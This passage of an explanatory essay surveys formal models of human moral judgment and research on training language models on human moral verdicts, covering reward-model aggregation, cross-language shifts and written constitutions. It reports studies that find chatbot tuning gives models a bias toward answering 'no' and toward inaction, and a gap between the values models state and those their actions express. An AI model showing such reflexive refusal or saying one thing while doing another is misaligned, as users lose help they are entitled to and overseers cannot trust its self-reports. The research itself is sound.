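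The model tests whether the agent intended an effect by removing that effect from the plan and checking whether the agent would still act. The agent would still throw the switch if the workman survived, so his death is a side effect. The rescue of the five is intended, because the agent would have no reason to act without it. In the loop case, the agent intends the trolley to hit the man but doesn't intend his death, because hitting him would stop the trolley even if he survived.

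If P is the probability that the agent intended harm, permissibility is a weighted average of two scores:

intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.3 − P)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

Suppose Hank diverts a trolley from five people to one, and an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he did it in order to kill. The scores are 0.80 and 0.77, so the model predicts that about 80 percent of people will find his action permissible. If he diverts it from one person to five and the observer puts the chance at 90 percent, the scores are 0.01 and 0.23, and the model predicts that about 6 percent will.

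The researchers had 100 people judge 11 layouts, with strangers or Hank's brother on the tracks. Killing two strangers to save one looks malicious, but people were more forgiving when the one he saved was his brother, presumably because they thought he acted out of loyalty. The model reproduces this by letting a brother count for as much as 30 strangers if Hank puts loved ones first. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average answers, which is a very close fit, but the model has five adjustable parameters, not counting the constants in the two scores. A harder test would be to predict answers to layouts that weren't used to set those parameters.

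People don't only judge such trade-offs but also make them. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, give a formula for weighing one's own welfare against other people's:

value = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × the sum of (α × welfare) for each other person

Here γ is how much a person cares about others in general, from 0 to 1, and α is the weight they give a particular individual. Suppose helping lowers your own welfare by 2 and raises the recipient's by 3, and γ is 0.5. If your sister has an α of 1, helping her is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 × 3 = 0.5, so you help. For a stranger with an α of 0.1, the total is −0.85, so you don't. If the same effort would help seven such strangers, the total is 0.05, which is just enough for you to help.

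The weights come from general relationships, such as kinship, group membership and past favors. A child who watches adults choose can infer how they weigh these relationships, then adopt the weights of people the child values. Someone who becomes fond of one outsider may come to give more weight to the whole group. Simulations of 20 artificial agents show that such learning is possible, but not that children learn this way.

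### Universalization and agreement

None of these models easily explains why people think they should vote, since one vote almost never changes the result. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Becoming a dentist passes this test even though society would collapse if everyone did it, because everyone already feels free to become one and few want to.

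In a hypothetical case, a lake can support three users of a powerful new fishing hook. If more than three people use it, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, two people, including John, would like to use it. In the second, ten people, including John, would like to, but the other nine have decided not to. In both versions, John catches more fish and the fish population survives.

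The model compares two imaginary worlds, one where nobody feels free to use the hook and one where all n people who want to use it do:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ × (U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U is the total welfare in each world, τ is how strongly welfare affects the verdict, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. Let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out, and let τ = 3 and β = −1. With two people interested in using the hook, the probability that someone finds John's act acceptable is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73 percent. With ten, it is 1 / (1 + e²), or 12 percent. A model based on actual consequences gives the same verdict in both cases, because it compares nobody using the hook with John alone using it. A model based on existing rules does too, because no rule forbids the hook.

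In the experiment, the lake had 20 vacationers. When nobody else was interested in using the hook, 76 percent of participants accepted John's use of it, compared with 44 percent when everyone was interested. In another version, everyone was interested but had a personal commitment to traditional fishing. John's use was accepted by 51 percent of participants if too many hooks would destroy the fish, and by 93 percent if any number was safe. Copying other people's disapproval can't explain that difference, because the others behaved identically in both conditions. The pattern persisted when John ran a tour boat and didn't depend on the fish, so participants weren't only considering whether his own plan would defeat itself.

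Levine's team asked each person to judge John's act for six different numbers of interested people. Fifty-five percent always accepted it and 18 percent always rejected it. The team fitted the formula only to the other 27 percent, whose approval dropped mainly where the number of interested people passed the lake's limit. The same τ and β worked for a lake that collapsed at 7 users and one that collapsed at 13. The fit improved when the researchers replaced the idealized values of U with other participants' ratings of how bad each outcome would be (AIC fell from 621 to 609; lower is better). The model therefore gives a good description of the minority whose answers varied with the numbers.

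Children aged 4 to 11 were also more accepting of an action when nobody else wanted to do it, although Kohlberg had thought that such reasoning usually required philosophical training. But about four in five gave the same answer whether or not others in the story wanted to do it, so most showed no sign of this reasoning.

Resource-rational contractualism is a theory of when people use rules, consequences or universalization to make moral judgments. Contractualism is the view that right conduct is what everyone affected could agree to. According to the theory, because real negotiations are slow, people approximate their results with shortcuts and think harder when more is at stake. Following a familiar rule takes little effort. Universalizing takes more because, as *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) explains, it requires a lot of information about the situation. *Contractualist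 Moral Cognition* also describes virtual bargaining, which means imagining what the parties would agree to if they could talk. For example, if you need an absent neighbor's ladder to rescue a child, you can be fairly sure the neighbor would agree to let you take it.

The theory is hard to refute unless it predicts who will use which shortcut. It can explain the 55 percent who always accepted John's act as people relying on a low-effort rule, but it could have explained most other results the same way. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how people choose between strategies.

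### What the models leave out

All four kinds of model start with facts that someone has already selected. The experimenters told participants how many people wanted the hook and when the fish would die out. Someone judging a real situation has to notice that these facts matter and that the color of John's boat does not. Universalization also requires choosing a principle. "Anyone may use the hook" has very different consequences from "anyone named John may use it", and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

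Cultural differences are also difficult for these models to explain. On Yasawa, intent had no significant overall effect on judgments. Lowering the weight of 0.8 that the inverse-planning model gives to intention would describe the islanders' answers without explaining them. Reinforcement learning and the 2017 model of moral learning offer a better explanation because they describe how people could acquire different values, but they need evidence from children growing up in different societies. An innate grammar is harder to reconcile with cultural differences, unless it includes settings that a culture can change.

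Language models can pick out facts from ordinary text, so they could supply the inputs that formal models lack. Recent proposals apply contractualist models to AI. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that AI systems should use shortcuts to approximate what the people affected would agree to. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which is intended for social robots and chatbots, compares the reasons each affected person would have for rejecting a principle and leaves out considerations unrelated to anyone's interests. A system built this way would therefore struggle to predict that people condemn a man for eating his dead dog, or that they refuse to let a species die out whatever the benefit.

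Matching people's verdicts also doesn't show that a system judges as they do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that language models can give humanlike verdicts while attributing different motives to the people they judge. Suppose a system agrees that Hank may save his brother even if two strangers die as a result, but attributes his choice to dislike of the strangers instead of loyalty to his brother. It will then give the wrong answer if asked whether Hank can be trusted with strangers when his brother isn't there.

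## Training AI on human moral judgments

Language models learn from what people have written and from how people rate the models' answers, rather than calculating verdicts with any of these formulas. They may therefore pick up the weaknesses of human moral judgment.

### Text, labels and comparisons

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, including advice columns, court reports and arguments on Reddit. Nobody labels this text as moral instruction, but to predict how a story about a betrayed friend continues, a model has to learn something about how people judge betrayal.

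Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models represent moral foundations internally in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. For each foundation, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read stories about violations of that foundation, then subtracted the average activity for other stories. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space. The model's activity on posts that people had labeled with a foundation tended to line up with that foundation's direction, and pushing the activity along the direction changed the model's moral answers. This structure was present after pretraining, and later training changed only parts of it.

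The researchers take the separate directions as evidence that moral judgment rests on several foundations rather than a single dimension of harm. This evidence is weak, because a model could tell stories about sex from stories about disobedience by subject alone, even if people condemned both for the harm they saw in them.

Language models can also pick up human biases from text. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars too readily.

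A more direct method is to train a model on cases with human verdicts attached. ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2021, contains short cases about everyday wrongs, duties, justice, welfare and character. In the same year, the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system trained on about 1.7 million human judgments. It gave a verdict on any act that a visitor typed in. Visitors soon found that adding a phrase like "if it makes everyone happy" could change the verdict from disapproval to approval.

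Today's chatbots learn more from preference comparisons, in which annotators choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to score the chosen answers higher, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Because annotators compare whole answers, their choices combine moral judgments with opinions about tone, length and helpfulness.

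### How disagreement disappears

Suppose someone asks whether to report their brother's theft to the police. Answer A says yes and answer B says no, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer A. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which Blumenau and Lauderdale used to rank misdeeds. The formula fits the annotators' choices if A's reward exceeds B's by:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

A system that maximizes reward will then choose A every time. It would do the same if 51 annotators had preferred A (a reward gap of 0.04) or 99 had (a gap of 4.60). The 40 people who disagreed affect the size of the gap but not which answer the system chooses.

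Developers usually also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from how it behaved before this stage. If it started out equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty has weight β, the odds of A over B become e^(0.41/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the chatbot gives answer A 60 percent of the time, just as the annotators did. With a lighter penalty of β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives answer A 98 percent of the time and very little of the annotators' disagreement remains.

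Comparisons also leave out how much people care. The reward gap is 0.41 even if the 60 people have a mild preference and the other 40 have a strong moral conviction.

Labeled cases have a similar problem. Suppose 60 percent of a population thinks an act is wrong, and a dataset records the majority verdict of three random annotators. The label will be "wrong" about 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and "not wrong" the other 35 percent. Either way, the label looks as definite as one for an act that everyone condemns.

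### The same verdict for different reasons

A verdict doesn't include the reasons for it, so a model can learn to match people's verdicts without learning their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 cases from the ETHICS dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators in 88 to 89 percent of cases. For some kinds of case, people and models also chose reasons from a list. In the first two rows below, the score is the number of principles that both chose, divided by the number that either chose. In the other two, the score is how often both chose the same option.

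| Reasons | Two people | Two of the three models above | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why a claim is fair or unfair | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The last column also includes four smaller models. Its figures are low, as the researchers emphasize, but two people don't agree much more than a person and a model do, because most acts are wrong for several reasons and people mention different ones.

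Models and people favored different kinds of reasons when they judged excuses. In one case, a driver who should pay a toll refuses because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" most often, and the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. A system that rejects the excuse only because theft is wrong might accept a similar one from a driver who had borrowed the car, even though that driver would also owe the toll.

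The study had only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background. The reasons the models gave may also not be what produced their verdicts. Training on people's explanations as well as their verdicts wouldn't necessarily help, because people's explanations can be post hoc too. A model that imitated them might learn to write a convincing defense of any verdict.

### Answers that depend on the question

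People's moral judgments shift with wording, but some models' judgments shift more. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first study, with 285 human participants, the models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

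People showed no such preference for "no", so the models probably didn't learn it by copying human verdicts. The last study compared versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Training a model to behave as people think a good chatbot should can therefore introduce a bias that people don't have, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

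Newer models still have problems of this kind. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and separately varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which option came first, and how the options were labelled. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from favouring the word "no" and −0.21 from favouring the option printed last.

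GPT-5.6 Luna, also without extended reasoning, seemed almost unbiased on the usual test (−0.08). But when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. Both models' verdicts were much steadier when they rated acts on a scale. Across the models, free-text decisions also correlated well with the ratings (median 0.87). Much of the instability therefore comes from forcing a yes-or-no answer, as many safety tests do.

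The preference for inaction is harder to classify as a mistake. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 pairs of cases for *OMIT the Action*. In one version of a case about a badly injured deer, a friend will kill the deer painlessly if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you object. A model counts as showing omission bias if it recommends doing nothing in both versions, because doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it be killed in the second. Gemma 3 12B did this in 55 percent of pairs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 6 percent, although Gemini recommended intervening in both versions in another 23 percent. In each of three model families, the larger model showed less omission bias than the smaller one.

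Whether this is a mistake depends on one's ethical theory, as it does for people's omission bias. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that deciding which human biases to remove from a model is an ethical choice. Answering "no" to both questions about the roommate is different, because no moral theory recommends both leaving the call and staying on it.

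Lee's group also tested whether reasoning reduces omission bias. The bias fell when models stated a moral principle before answering, though some of this drop came from models recommending action in both versions. It rose when models answered first, argued against their answer and then answered again. The researchers suggest that a model that has already recommended inaction uses its reasoning to justify that recommendation, much as Haidt thinks people do. But omission bias also rose when models imagined the reversed case before giving a final answer, and this explanation fits that result less well.

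### Languages and cultures

Most psychology samples come from a few rich countries, and a model's training data can be just as narrow. In Wu and Piper (2026), *Lessons Without Borders?*, people from 14 countries read summaries of novels in their own languages and wrote the moral of each story. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced similar morals, which people preferred to the human ones. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of values.

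This is better evidence that models reduce variety in general than that they erase cultural differences, because most of the variety was between individuals. Two people who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than two who didn't (a difference of 0.011 on a baseline similarity of 0.42, p = .054).

Models can also reach different verdicts in different languages. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested models on everyday conflicts from Reddit and a Chinese dataset. In one conflict, wealthy parents will support their son's pregnant girlfriend only if she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese.

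To find out why, the researchers had nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, read a story in one language and write their reasoning in the other. Changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. Testing a model only in English can therefore fail to show how it will judge the same case for a user in China.

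The models were also more lenient than Reddit users. On average, 13 of the models blamed the narrator in 40 percent of the Reddit cases, while Reddit users blamed the narrator in 54 percent. Reddit users don't represent people in general, but training a chatbot on users' ratings could easily teach it to take the user's side.

There is less evidence about why models' moral verdicts differ between languages. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, proposed that languages reflect how well institutions work where they are spoken, so a model might excuse tax evasion more readily in Bengali than in Danish. Six models' verdicts varied more across nine languages when a story only hinted at failing institutions than when institutions played no part. But the main planned comparison, between stories that hinted at the failure and stories that stated it, was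 not significant (p = .086).

Recruiting annotators from more countries would make the data more representative, but developers would still lose the differences between annotators if they combined all the answers into one reward.

### Verdicts and conduct

People's moral judgments predict their conduct only weakly, so training a model to make good judgments may not make it act well. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The researchers asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

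The models' moral verdicts nearly always favored reporting, but they predicted that people would often stay silent, especially about friends and family. When asked what they themselves would do, the models gave answers closer to their verdicts than to these predictions. The researchers see this as rigid and insensitive to relationships. It could equally be a strength, since people who fail to do what they think is right are not obviously a good example to follow.

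More importantly, the third question asks for a prediction, and the models didn't actually report anyone. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites several studies that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions express. Developers who want to know how an AI agent will treat a confidential file have to give it one and observe its behavior, as Bostyn's group observed people's behavior in its experiment with mice and electric shocks.

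### Why use human verdicts at all

The main argument for training AI on people's verdicts is that the verdicts reflect exceptions nobody has written down. Most people think it is wrong to cut in line, but would let someone go to the front of a cafeteria line to pick up a spoon. They would probably object if ten people did it, or if the person came back with a tray of food. No list of rules could cover every such case, but a model that has learned from many verdicts may handle new cases well. Current models' high agreement with human verdicts on ETHICS suggests that they have learned many of these exceptions.

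This argument is strongest for ordinary cases on which people agree. It doesn't show that the majority is right about a contested case, or that people's judgments are a good guide to questions nobody has faced, such as what one AI agent owes another.

### Written principles

Developers increasingly combine human feedback with written principles. Anthropic introduced a method called constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model compares answers according to such principles and its choices replace some of those made by human annotators. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The company says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the document gives the reasons behind its guidance and plays a crucial part in training. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) describes it as an 84-page attempt to instill good judgment instead of a list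 of rules, which according to the constitution "often fail to anticipate every situation".

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and showing care for those affected. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the aim is for models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that developers and users direct the models within boundaries OpenAI sets.

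People can read and criticize written principles, which is an advantage over a reward model. But a few employees decide what goes into them, and a model may not follow them. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI likewise says its current models don't fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Examples can help explain a principle, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

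Principles also don't remove the need for human judgments. A model told to minimize harm has to decide what counts as harm and who is vulnerable to it, and liberals and conservatives disagree about that. The model has learned what "harm" means largely from human text.

### Votes, distributions and reflection

A developer can ask the public to choose the principles instead of leaving them to employees. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. This makes the choice of principles more legitimate, at least for Americans. But selecting statements that most groups support leaves out contested questions, where it matters most who decides. Votes on general principles may also misrepresent how people judge actual cases. In Blumenau and Lauderdale's study, American liberals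 and conservatives disagreed much more about general statements in a questionnaire than about concrete acts.

Another option is to keep the whole distribution of views. Wu and Piper favor this for story morals, where there is no single correct answer. A chatbot could tell the person with the thieving brother that about 60 percent of people would report him and explain why the others wouldn't. Telling a random 60 percent of users to report him and the rest not to would also preserve the distribution, but it would be useless as advice. An agent that has to act must still choose one action, and the percentages depend on whose views the developer counts. Some of the views will also be prejudices that a developer has good reason to leave out.

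Developers could instead try to model considered judgments, the verdicts people reach after learning the facts, hearing objections and comparing similar cases. This would correct some known errors, since people removed about half of their inconsistencies when they saw two equivalent cases side by side. It wouldn't correct all of them, since the order of the cases affected the judgments of even philosophers who were told to reflect. Developers would also have to decide how much reflection is enough and which arguments people should hear. A model could predict what people would conclude after a month of discussion, but checking the prediction would require people to spend a month discussing the question.
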